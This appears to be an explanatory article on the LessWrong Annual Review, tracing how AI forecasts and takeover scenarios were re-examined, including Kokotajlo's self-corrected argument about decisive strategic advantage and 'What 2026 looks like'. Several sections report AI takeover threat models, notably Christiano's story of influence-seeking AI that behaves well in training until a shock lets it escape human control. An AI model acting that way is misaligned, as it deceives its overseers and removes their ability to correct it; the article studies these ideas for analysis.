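# The LessWrong Annual Review as a hindsight check on AI forecasts and scenarios

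## What is the LessWrong Annual Review, and how does it work?

In the LessWrong Annual Review, users of LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, write assessments of posts that are one to two years old and vote on which were the most valuable. Each round is named after the year its posts were published. The first, the 2018 Review, opened in November 2019. The latest to finish, the 2024 Review, ran from December 2025 to February 2026. LessWrong likens the exercise to peer review, though it takes place a year or more after publication and anyone can take part.

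Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009. Much of the early public argument about how advanced AI might arrive, and what might then go wrong, took place there. So in the review, people who make many claims about the future of AI regularly reread those claims with hindsight.

The claims differ in how easy they are to check. A forecast is a claim about the future that later events can show to be right or wrong, such as that an AI system will pass a specific exam by a given year. A scenario describes a course of events, such as a company automating its own research, pulling ahead of its rivals and then losing control of its systems. Some authors attach dates and probabilities to a scenario, but others offer it only as one way things could go, which makes it much harder to judge afterwards whether they were right.

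Timelines and takeoff come up constantly. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of capability, often human level. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A gradual takeoff is called slow or soft, and an abrupt one is called fast or hard. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, since someone can think human-level AI is decades away and still expect takeoff to last a week.

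LessWrong also has an everyday scoring system called karma. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score counts as karma for both the piece and its author. Readers can also cast a "strong" vote, which has more weight if they have more karma themselves. Most of this voting happens while a post is new, and the founders of the review did not much trust it as a guide to lasting value.

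### Why the review began

Raemon (a username), a member of the team that runs the site, gave the reasons for the review in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, the November 2019 launch post. Raemon argued that comments and votes nudge authors towards controversy, while a careful post may draw few comments because it leaves less to criticise. Once a post drops off the front page, people tend to forget it, whatever its merits. Raemon's model was physics, where new ideas go into journals and the important and true ones end up in textbooks. LessWrong had an active equivalent of the journals but little that resembled the textbooks. Its highest honour was "curated" status, which Raemon did not consider a high bar.

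Raemon was unsure about most of the design, including whether a crowd or a few trusted people should do the judging, but was confident that the review should cover older posts. The launch post lists three goals: better long-term rewards for authors, a "Best of 2018" collection in print and online, and common knowledge of what the community really thinks about its disputed posts. The third goal bears most directly on forecasts. Karma does not distinguish posts upvoted because everyone agrees with them from posts upvoted because they are exciting hypotheses. Raemon hoped that a vote in hindsight would show which posts seemed useful and which seemed "epistemically sound", meaning roughly well reasoned and well supported.

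Five years later, the emphasis had shifted. In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, the launch post of December 2024, Raemon wrote that the overt purpose was to produce a list of the best posts, and a secondary one was to reward authors for work that lasts. Raemon considered these only about half the point. The other half was a "side effect", in which two months of voting and arguing get people to think as a group about how ideas fit together. Nobody can reward deep understanding directly, so the review gives people a contest to care about, in the hope that this leads them to think deeply. Raemon also admitted to wondering every November whether the review is worth doing.

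RobertM, another member of the team, made the case more bluntly when launching the 2024 Review, under the heading *Are we full of bullshit?* RobertM argued that most of what LessWrong discusses has neither the proofs of mathematics nor the clean experiments of much of physics. Even when people can run replicable experiments on AI models, it is unclear how much the results bear on the questions that motivated them, such as whether and when AI will kill everyone. So someone has to go back to the posts that excited people and check whether they still make sense.

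### One round from nomination to result

A round has three phases, which last about two, four and two weeks.

In the first phase, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. One positive vote puts a post on a dashboard where other voters can find it, and two move it to the next phase. The organisers added this stage to handle the growing number of posts, which rose from 1,500 in the first round to 4,250 in the 2021 Review. In 2019, only users with at least 1,000 karma could nominate, and they had to explain in writing how a post had been useful. For the 2023 Review, anyone whose account was created before 1 January 2023 could vote. Since the 2021 Review, users have also been able to nominate papers and blog posts from other sites, which matters especially for AI because so much of the research is published there.

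The second phase is a month of written reviews. A review is a special comment that assesses a post, and anyone can write one, including the post's author and people whose accounts are too new to vote. Raemon's suggested questions in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* include what the post adds, how it affected the reviewer's thinking and actions, whether its claims are accurate (and how the reviewer knows), and whether it contains a smaller claim that a reader could test. Voters learn more from a reviewer who has sent the post to seven people and can report what it helped them understand than from one who just calls it "great" or "overrated". Raemon wanted authors who review their own posts to say what they had learned since and whether they had changed their minds.

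A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, and a critical review counts. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* pointed out that the first person to criticise an unreviewed post therefore qualifies it for a vote it might otherwise have missed, so a critic does better to wait until someone who likes the post has reviewed it. The commenter proposed that critical reviews should not count towards the threshold. Someone replied that any review also brings the post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it.

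The organisers seem to have worried about getting too little criticism. Partway through the 2024 Review they extended the second phase, and in *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* they asked for more thorough reviews, especially critical ones, of the posts then in the lead. They had also stopped showing a running tally of the nomination votes, to discourage tactical voting.

In the third phase, users cast their final votes, and the voting page makes them at least skim a post's reviews before they choose a number. The moderators use the result as a strong guide to the "Best of" list but keep some editorial discretion.

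### What a vote costs and what it means

A voter can give a post a vote of strength 1, 4 or 9, or a negative vote, and each vote uses points from a budget of 500. A 1 uses 1 point, a 4 uses 10 and a 9 uses 45. This is a version of quadratic voting, in which the number of points a vote uses rises faster than its strength. The three amounts fit the formula n(n+1)/2 for a vote of strength n, because the first unit of strength takes 1 point, the second takes 2, and so on up to the ninth, which takes 9. In textbook quadratic voting, a vote uses n² points, so a 9 would use 81. Commenters on the 2023 launch post noticed the difference, and one suggested "triangular voting" as a better name.

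A voter who gives six posts a 9, twenty posts a 4 and thirty posts a 1 uses 6 × 45 + 20 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 500 points, exactly the 500 points allowed. Four more 9s would raise the total to 680. The organisers would then scale the votes down in proportion rather than reject the ballot. This presumably means multiplying each vote by 500/680, or about 0.74, so a 9 would count as roughly 6.6 and a 4 as roughly 2.9.

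One participant in the 2024 Review complained that 500 points is far too many, because only very active users will spend them all. The complaint has some merit. Eleven 9s use 495 points, so anyone who votes on eleven posts or fewer can give them all the top mark without penalty. Only 135 of the 363 voters in that Review cast six or more votes, so for at least 228 voters (63%), the limit forced no trade-offs.

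The organisers then weight each vote by the voter's standing on the site. In the first round, they restricted voting to users with 1,000 karma. Later they let other users vote but gave three times as much weight to votes from users above 1,000 karma. Raemon disliked the arbitrary cutoff, and since the 2023 Review the organisers have multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users fairly quickly reach a multiplier of about 6, most long-term users have 8 or 9, and a few have as much as 14. Each further step takes roughly twice as much karma as the one before. A vote of 9 adds 54 to a post's total if the voter's multiplier is 6, and 126 if it is 14.

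The organisers' guidance is that a vote of 1 means "it was good", a 4 means "it was quite important" and a 9 means "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". Truth is not an explicit criterion for these positive votes, but in the 2021 Review the label for a mild negative vote was "Misleading, harmful or unimportant". One participant objected at the time that the two ends of the scale did not match. A voter can in good faith give a 9 to a post whose forecast failed, if the post taught people something, and a 1 to a forecast that came true but changed nobody's mind.

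### How 4,826 posts became 50

LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and 671 of them, or 13.9%, received a nomination. Of those, 196 ended with at least one review and a positive total, which is 4.1% of the year's posts. The organisers selected 50 of these, or 1.0% of the year's posts. Most of the year's posts, 4,155 in all, dropped out at the start because nobody nominated them, whether they had aged badly or people had forgotten them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, took first place and had six posts among the 50.

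| | 2018 Review | 2023 Review | 2024 Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts from that year | about 1,500 | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | – | 662 (10.6%) | 671 (13.9%) |
| Voted on (2018); reviewed, with a positive total (2023, 2024) | 75 (5.0%) | 209 (3.3%) | 196 (4.1%) |
| Selected | – | 50 (0.8%) | 50 (1.0%) |
| People who wrote reviews | 39 | 100 | 94 |
| Voters | 59 | 408 | 363 |

Pace's *2018 Review* reports that 59 of the 430 eligible users (13.7%) voted in the first round, and 39 users wrote 120 reviews, about three each. The number of voters has since grown sixfold, helped by the looser entry rules, while the number of reviewers has grown to about two and a half times the original figure. Both numbers fell slightly between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

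The apparent doubling of nominations after the 2022 Review may reflect a difference in counting. In *The LessWrong 2022 Review review phase*, RobertM reported 291 nominated posts for the 2021 Review and 339 for the 2022 Review. The figure for the next round was 662, but a participant found only 392 posts listed as nominated after the discussion phase had begun. The larger figure probably includes posts with a single vote, which didn't meet the threshold.

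Posts about the future of AI have ranked well since the first Review. In that vote, 20 of the 75 posts were about AI, and Paul Christiano's "Arguments about fast takeoff" came fourth with 98 points, while the winner had 209. In the 2023 Review's published ranking of 214 posts, "AI Timelines" came ninth and "What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds" came twelfth.

### Books, prizes and prediction markets

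The team first rewarded winning posts by publishing them in printed books, which covered the 2018, 2019 and 2020 Reviews. The last of these came out in August 2023. The books were handsome, but they were slow to make and constantly took up staff time, and few of the site's readers ever held one. The team made none for the 2021 Review and instead worked on the "Best of LessWrong" pages, where the winning posts now appear with artwork and short summaries.

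The first round also offered cash prizes, with $2,000 for top posts and up to $2,000 for reviewers. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, won the top reviewing prize of $300. Organisers' lists show prizes through the 2021 Review and none after that. Raemon described the payments as a patch for a deeper problem: reviews vanished from view soon after people wrote them. Since the 2023 Review, any review with 10 or more karma appears beside the winning post wherever the site features that post. For example, "AI Control", which won that round, appears with a one-line version of the researcher John Wentworth's case against it.

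The team has also added prediction markets, in which users bet on whether a post with more than 100 karma will finish in the top 50 of its year. If the market's probability is above 50%, the post's karma score turns gold. One such play-money market, *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, opened at 14% and later stood at 24%. Traders in these markets are predicting how LessWrong users will vote a year or so later, which is a different skill from predicting AI.

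Posts from 2025 are next in line.

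## What did authors and readers find when they re-examined scenario arguments?

LessWrong users often argue about scenarios that nobody can check yet, such as a single AI project becoming able to take over the world. Reviewers can still check whether the argument for expecting such a scenario is sound. The clearest example comes from the 2019 Review. In January 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later wrote the scenario "What 2026 looks like", reviewed one of his own posts, explained that a central step in its argument was wrong, and advised against including the post among the year's best.

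### How a gradual takeoff could still have one winner

Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues that even gradual AI progress could give one group or AI system a lead large enough to take over the world. Whoever has that lead might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularised a scenario in which a single project gains this kind of lead by building an AI that rapidly improves itself. Sceptics replied that technology rarely advances so suddenly. They expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, in which many firms and countries advance together, copy one another and combine against anyone who gets too far ahead. They often cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

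Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan for the sake of argument. He still put the chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He restated the case more carefully in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where it goes roughly like this:

1. The question is how likely a decisive strategic advantage is, given a soft takeoff.
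2. During a soft takeoff, a technological lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough.
3. So a soft takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage if some project starts with a lead of that size and keeps it for a few years.
4. Leads of that size are fairly common today, and one could well exist in AI research.
5. There is a reasonable chance that the leader would keep it.
6. So there is a reasonable chance of a decisive strategic advantage.

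Step 2 comes from military history. Kokotajlo thought the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier at several points in the past 300 years. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player wins about 90% of the time. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.

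Step 5 depends on the leading project keeping its secrets and staying funded. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying, which would still depend on ordinary people, companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. The leading project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries straight away, because investors or a parent company could support it for years. DeepMind's parent was doing this at the time, at a cost of something like a billion dollars a year.

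Some of the post's arithmetic was imprecise. In its closing sketch, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months, which Kokotajlo equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, the range in Christiano's slogan, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. Much of that falls short of the 30 years that the historical argument needs, unless takeoff is by then even faster than the slogan's range.

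### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake in step 5. He had confused two measures of a project's lead, the number of ideas it has that its rivals lack and the time those rivals would need to catch up. When everyone's research speeds up, rivals get through the same number of ideas sooner, so the lead in time shrinks even if the leader never leaks anything.

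Suppose a project has hoarded 300 ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so they are three years behind. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same hoard puts the project only 0.3 years ahead, or less than four months. The table extends the example and adds the lead that step 2 requires, assuming that progress before takeoff matches the pace of the Industrial Revolution.

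| Pace of progress | Ideas rivals gain per year | Lead given by 300 hoarded ideas | Lead needed to take over | Needed lead, in ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before takeoff | 100 | 3 years | 30 years | 3,000 |
| 10 times faster | 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 3,000 |
| 100 times faster | 10,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years | 3,000 |

Kokotajlo's original argument treated a three-year lead at today's pace as a three-year lead at the pace of takeoff. In this example, the project has 300 ideas and needs 3,000, however fast the world is moving. In his self-review, Kokotajlo says closing that gap is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

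The leader's hoard could grow during takeoff, and Kokotajlo used a toy model to work out how much that helps. In the model, a project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it already has access to, and it can keep each discovery secret or share it. If every project keeps everything secret, a leader with 200 ideas and a rival with 100, both doubling their stock every year, will have 1,600 and 800 after three years. The gap has widened from 100 ideas to 800, but the rival is still one year behind.

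Kokotajlo's analogy was two identical cars accelerating up a motorway slip road, one starting three seconds before the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they are still three seconds apart on the motorway.

Real projects also rely heavily on public research. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, most of what speeds it up also speeds up its rivals equally. In the car analogy, a strong wind is pushing both cars. The front car pulls slightly further ahead in distance, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

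A reader asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo said maybe, and admitted that the model was "a bit janky". It assumed that power comes from a lead in time, but also that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. The last column of the table suggests that measuring the lead in ideas would make the model tidier but the argument would still fail, because the project would still have to increase its hoard of ideas tenfold. Kokotajlo thought that a model based on ideas would gain strong support if someone could show that the lead needed for conquest had shortened in step with the rate of new ideas, but nobody in the discussion had such data.

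### What Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo still stood by steps 2 and 4, that a short lead would be enough during takeoff and that leads of that length are common. He admitted that he had not investigated either in detail, but he had thought about them for a while and had not come across a convincing counterargument.

Some commenters on the original post criticized step 2. One pointed out that the United States had roughly a 30-year technological lead when it invaded Afghanistan, but the invasion still ended in political defeat. The same commenter thought that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would have run out of fuel. Another objected that the 30-year figure comes from countries that were already a large part of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one part in 100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times, while a great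 power might need three doublings.

Kokotajlo answered the point about size with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled it three years later. He had already made a longer argument of this kind in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), where he warned that he was no historian and had not studied the cases in detail. So the steps that survived the self-review are not especially well supported, because they rest on contested history and rereading an argument is a poor way to settle historical disputes.

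As far as Kokotajlo could tell, none of the commenters had caught the mistake in step 5, although many had attacked that step. They mainly objected that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less than its rivals, and that in a booming economy even rich backers are soon poor compared with the firms that do sell. This also implies that the project's lead shrinks, but for a different reason.

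Kokotajlo had already noticed the mistake before the Review, while writing a reply to his critics a few months after publishing the post. The improved version he had promised within two weeks never appeared. More than a year later, someone nudged him to review the post for the 2019 Review, and he thanked that person for getting him to "finally get all this off my chest". His review was still useful because it made the problem public, and anyone who read the post in the meantime would have had no warning.

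One reader disagreed with the recommendation against including the post. The title claimed only that a soft takeoff *can* still lead to a decisive strategic advantage, and the correction did not rule that out, so the reader thought ordinary editing could fix the post. Kokotajlo agreed that the claim survived but said that the argument for it had been overturned and now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely progress is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to stay far ahead, and this spread is a large part of what makes a takeoff soft. He said that fixing the post would turn it into a completely different one.

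I think Kokotajlo had the stronger argument. "Can" is a weak word, and the 2019 post had given a probability of at least 30%, which depended on the step he withdrew. He still thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, so the case then depends on how concentrated AI research is.

The reader copied the disagreement into a review on the original post shortly before the deadline so that voters would see it. Another reviewer leaned towards taking Kokotajlo at his word. The post tied for 86th of the 115 posts in the published vote ranking. That fits the author's advice, but it is impossible to tell from the ranking how much the self-review influenced the vote.

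### A catastrophe without much detail

By the time of the self-review, Kokotajlo found a different scenario more plausible, a version of the second story in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). That post came first in the same vote.

In Christiano's first story, machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals they care about, such as fewer actual crimes. Society gradually falls under the control of systems that pursue the measurable goals, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In the second story, training produces AI systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to get it. They behave well until some shock makes a few of them fail. The failures then spread through other automated systems until people can no longer recover control.

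The reviewers mostly liked it. The user orthonormal strongly recommended including it, as a counterweight to the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Another user, niplav, thought the first story was already happening, since many people seem to have lost control of their attention to the internet, but had not researched this and called it an intuition. niplav had more doubts about the second story, because it would need AI systems of very different abilities to turn on humans at around the same time. Yet each would gain by moving first, and an early attempt would put people on their guard. Even so, niplav thought this half held up "pretty well".

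The alignment researcher Rohin Shah nominated Christiano's post while conceding that it was light on concrete details. Richard Ngo, another researcher, was more critical. In an ordinary comment rather than a formal review, he described going back to the post for examples of influence-seeking AI and finding it "all very vague". He objected that it left unclear what the failing systems would do, how a recoverable shock would differ from an unrecoverable one, whether AI systems would need to control armies, and how well they would have to cooperate. After rereading it, he thought the scenario less likely than before.

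There was already evidence that the vagueness had misled readers. Soon after Christiano's post appeared, Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, complained that its wording led readers to think no robot armies would seize control. A Vox article had presented the first story as one in which humans become irrelevant but do not die out. Christiano replied that armies were an important part of the second story and agreed that he had miscommunicated how things would end.

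Kokotajlo's argument had steps and numbers, so his mistake was easy to state once someone had seen it. Christiano's stories contained far fewer specifics for critics to challenge. That complaint still came up in the 2023 Review, where a reviewer found it striking how few stories described a realistic AI catastrophe concretely, and noted that the few exceptions were about fast takeoffs and direct takeover.

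### Later rounds

In the 2023 Review, one reviewer called Tom Davidson's model of takeoff speeds "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff", where AGI means AI with roughly human-level general abilities. The reviewer encouraged people to try the model and perhaps read the research behind it. The word "unfortunately" suggests that the praise partly reflects a lack of competing models. The review helps readers choose a model to start from, but gives them no reason to trust its outputs.

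Other reviewers have tested an argument by asking what else it would prove. A post in the 2024 Review attacked a common argument that training will probably give AI bad goals because many different goals would fit the training data equally well. One reviewer disliked much of the post but thought its main point important: many different functions also fit any set of training data, so the same reasoning seems to imply that neural networks should fail on new examples, when in practice they often do well. The reviewer first gave the post "a very grudging +9", then cut the vote to +1, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes.

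L Rudolf L's 2024 post on capital after AGI argued that once AI can replace human labour, owning capital will matter more than ever, and people who have only their work to offer will lose much of their power. In a self-review, L Rudolf L still considered the post good and important but said people kept misunderstanding it. They had mostly discussed whether individuals should save money before AGI and how bad inequality between humans would be, neither of which was the post's central subject.

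Another reviewer of that post argued that a counterargument from the blogger Scott Alexander relied too heavily on the wealthy being generous towards distant strangers. Such generosity depends on culture, which the reviewer expected superintelligent AI to change greatly and in ways that are hard to predict. The reviewer sided with L Rudolf L and considered it more or less a gamble whether the generosity would last.

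## Which AI forecasts held up when events could test them?

Kokotajlo's best-known LessWrong post, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), described one plausible course for AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. Because it gave dates, events could test it, whereas readers could check his argument about soft takeoff only by rereading it. He published the post more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when GPT-3 was the most famous language model.

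### A story written forwards

Kokotajlo observed that most authors start with an ending and arrange the plot to reach it. He instead wrote down what seemed likely for 2022, took that as given, asked what would follow in 2023, and so on. He didn't expect every detail to come true. If a story contains 35 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%.

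In the story, hype builds through 2022 and 2023. The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within about a year. In 2024 companies stop making models much bigger, the hype fades a little and the chip shortage eases. By 2025 developers get better answers by running models for longer in "bureaucracies", where several AI processes pass work to one another. AI also matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful.

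Much of the story is about politics. Governments, parties and companies use AI to persuade and censor people, until the internet splits into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Chatbots learn to talk about their feelings in whatever way their training rewards.

The post finished ninth of 149 in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, published in February 2023, when only the first of the five years it covered had passed. Kokotajlo had reviewed it himself shortly after ChatGPT's launch and still thought it was great. He had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda, though he wasn't sure why. AI that could play Diplomacy had come sooner than he expected, but in a form that was less useful for other tasks. The public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT reassured him that the chatbot part of his forecast was roughly on trend.

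Kokotajlo was more concerned that readers had missed where the story was going. He had stopped at 2026 because 2027 was hard to write, and in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world. He suspected that people who expected AGI to take 20 years or more thought the published part sounded about right. So he asked them to name any ability that AI would need for a takeover but did not already have, at least in a weak form, in the story.

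One reader replied that AGI would come in the mid-2030s, and that surrounding the sun with solar collectors within eight years was practically impossible. Kokotajlo asked for disagreements about what would happen by 2026, but the thread mostly discussed nanobots and thermodynamics. Someone could evidently accept most of the predictions through 2026 and still reject the ending, so accuracy up to 2026 is only limited support for a takeover in 2027.

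### Thirty-five predictions, graded in an hour

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), another LessWrong user split the story's first three years into 35 predictions and graded each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share fully right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
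| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row here differs from the published one, which lists 8 partly right and 6 wrong. Those figures don't match the yearly rows, and with the 19 right they add up to 33. A commenter spotted both errors but concluded that the overall total should be 37. The printed total of 35 is correct.

Accuracy fell each year, as one would expect in a story where each year builds on the one before. Five of the seven wrong predictions were about 2024. Still, more than half of the 35 predictions came true in full, although Kokotajlo had offered the story as only one way things might go.

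The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relying mostly on intuition and occasionally running a quick search. Some predictions were vague, such as "the hype is building" for 2022. The grader gave each prediction 0 to 2 for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant that people generally knew it already and 5 meant that there was no trend to go on. The post gives the average correctness as 1.43, but the table's rows imply 1.34.

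The grader was most impressed by three claims: that revenue would soon cover training costs, that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In June 2024 the research group Epoch AI gave that same number as its central estimate for the largest run. The two claims that seemed furthest off were that the hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would relieve the chip shortage. Seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but none could make the most advanced chips.

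Graders disagreed on whether the claim about bigger models held up. One singled it out as a triumph. A year later, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and listed the claim among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models in 2024. Kokotajlo agreed.

### What Kokotajlo got wrong

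In the interview, Kokotajlo was happiest with the order of technical developments he had predicted. He had expected models that predict text to become chatbots, then to reason by writing notes to themselves, then to work as agents, and he had the timing roughly right. He thought he had slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talked regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he put the real number in the billions.

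His political forecasts did worse. *Introducing AI 2027*, which launched his next scenario, lists the predicted rise in AI propaganda among the story's clear errors. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but added that the effect might be as large as he had feared and still be invisible, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That possibility makes the forecast very hard to refute. The more specific version, in which religious conservatives build their own separate set of internet services, didn't happen. Elon Musk bought Twitter instead, and many people on the left still use it.

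Two events happened much earlier than in Kokotajlo's story. In late 2022, the United States restricted chip exports to China, which the story placed in mid-2024, and AI reached a high level at Diplomacy, which the story placed in 2025. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Diplomacy system, Cicero, had an advantage because its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. He had also expected developers to build agents by training language models on games, but they used maths, coding and web research problems instead. He hadn't worked out how expensive it would be for a model to process video games, or how little extra money a company could make from it.

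He changed his mind twice about how chatbots would talk about their feelings. The story predicted that bland denials of having feelings would bore users, so companies would gradually move towards chatbots with more interesting things to say about themselves. In October 2023 he reversed this prediction because he expected a few large companies to resist that demand. By 2026 he thought the original prediction was partly right.

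In this story, claims about models, training and revenue mostly held up better than claims about politics or how fast companies could build chip factories. It is less clear how much foresight that took. Thane (2025), another LessWrong user, called the story surprisingly prescient but wondered whether it would have seemed ordinary to well-informed people in 2021. Kokotajlo recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him at the time that it seemed about right. His advantage over most readers may have been that he was watching the right trends.

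### Three timelines for the same jobs

In 2023 Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, spent three hours in a written discussion with Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. *AI Timelines* records their estimates of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

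Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from a model in which AI progress depends mainly on computing power. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years such a model would seem to have captured most of what mattered. If it had missed something important, he expected a much longer wait for AGI, since he saw no other clear route to it.

Cotra and Erdil also disagreed with Kokotajlo about how much delay to allow for. They thought complicated projects tend to overrun in proportion to their length, so a long forecast needs a large correction. Kokotajlo thought this applied to plans with many steps but not to trends, and argued that nobody halves the slope of a graph of chip performance to allow for delays.

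Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a quick route to AGI, and all three gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen.

| Stage | Date in the sketch | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Mid-2024 | Its developer trains it as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
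| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Mid-2025 | Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are said to be about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026 | AI does almost all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Mid-2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's jump at stage 5 came from taking "basically doing all the work by itself" to mean that AI could run the whole company. He said he would move much less if it could do only the research. One participant warned that the stages were too vague for people to agree later whether they had happened.

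In the 2023 Review, a reviewer thought the discussion held up "pretty well", in the sense that most of the disagreements were still unresolved. The reviewer had moved towards Kokotajlo's view and was now about halfway between his median of 4 years and Cotra's of 13, using the geometric mean, which is about 7 years. The reviewer still found Kokotajlo somewhat too aggressive about 2024. Kokotajlo replied that the sketch had been a thought experiment and placed events about a year earlier than his actual median.

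Erdil's expectations for the next decade had held up worst. He had suggested that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and that individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year in ten. The reviewer expected the gold medal in 2025, and AI systems did reach gold-medal scores that year. The reviewer also noted that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year. At that rate, OpenAI would pass $30 billion in 2026. Erdil acknowledged that AI had progressed faster than he expected and cut his estimate from 40 years to 30. He didn't cut it further because progress on working coherently over long tasks had stayed close to his expectations.

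Cotra had funded tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to master them in 2 to 3 years, but revised her view when they were on course to do it in 1 to 1.5. A commenter objected that on one of these tests, Cybench, models almost always failed at tasks that took people more than 40 minutes. Another replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so ordinary experts would need longer.

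Yet Cotra had been too optimistic about everyday products. She had expected an agent that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, but it hadn't arrived. She said that if it had, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. He pointed out that "What 2026 looks like" had useful assistants arriving only in 2026. Both had overestimated some effects of AI outside the laboratory, but Kokotajlo had also underestimated how many people would use chatbots. Their errors therefore don't support a simple rule about technical and social forecasts.

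In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly stage 4, a few months late. The date for the last stage has since passed without superintelligent AGI, but none of the three forecasters' median dates for AGI has arrived. The outcome at the end of 2027 will only partly settle their disagreement. Based on the starting row of the table, AGI by then would favour Kokotajlo over Cotra by 2.5 to 1 (50 to 20) and over Erdil by about 8 to 1. If AGI hasn't arrived, that would favour Cotra over Kokotajlo by only 1.6 to 1 (80 to 50), and Erdil over Kokotajlo by about 1.9 to 1.

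Kokotajlo and Erdil later agreed on a clearer test. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, has many ideas for machine learning experiments. He thought AI could probably do the work of the engineers he needed within four years, and Erdil thought it probably couldn't within 15. If AI can do that work within four years, Erdil will move towards Kokotajlo's view. Otherwise, Kokotajlo will move towards Erdil's.

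### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Old arguments are harder to judge when nobody agreed beforehand how to test them. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether AI was likely to "go FOOM", meaning that a single self-improving system would undergo a hard takeoff within weeks or hours. They debated again in person in 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected the material in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* in 2013.

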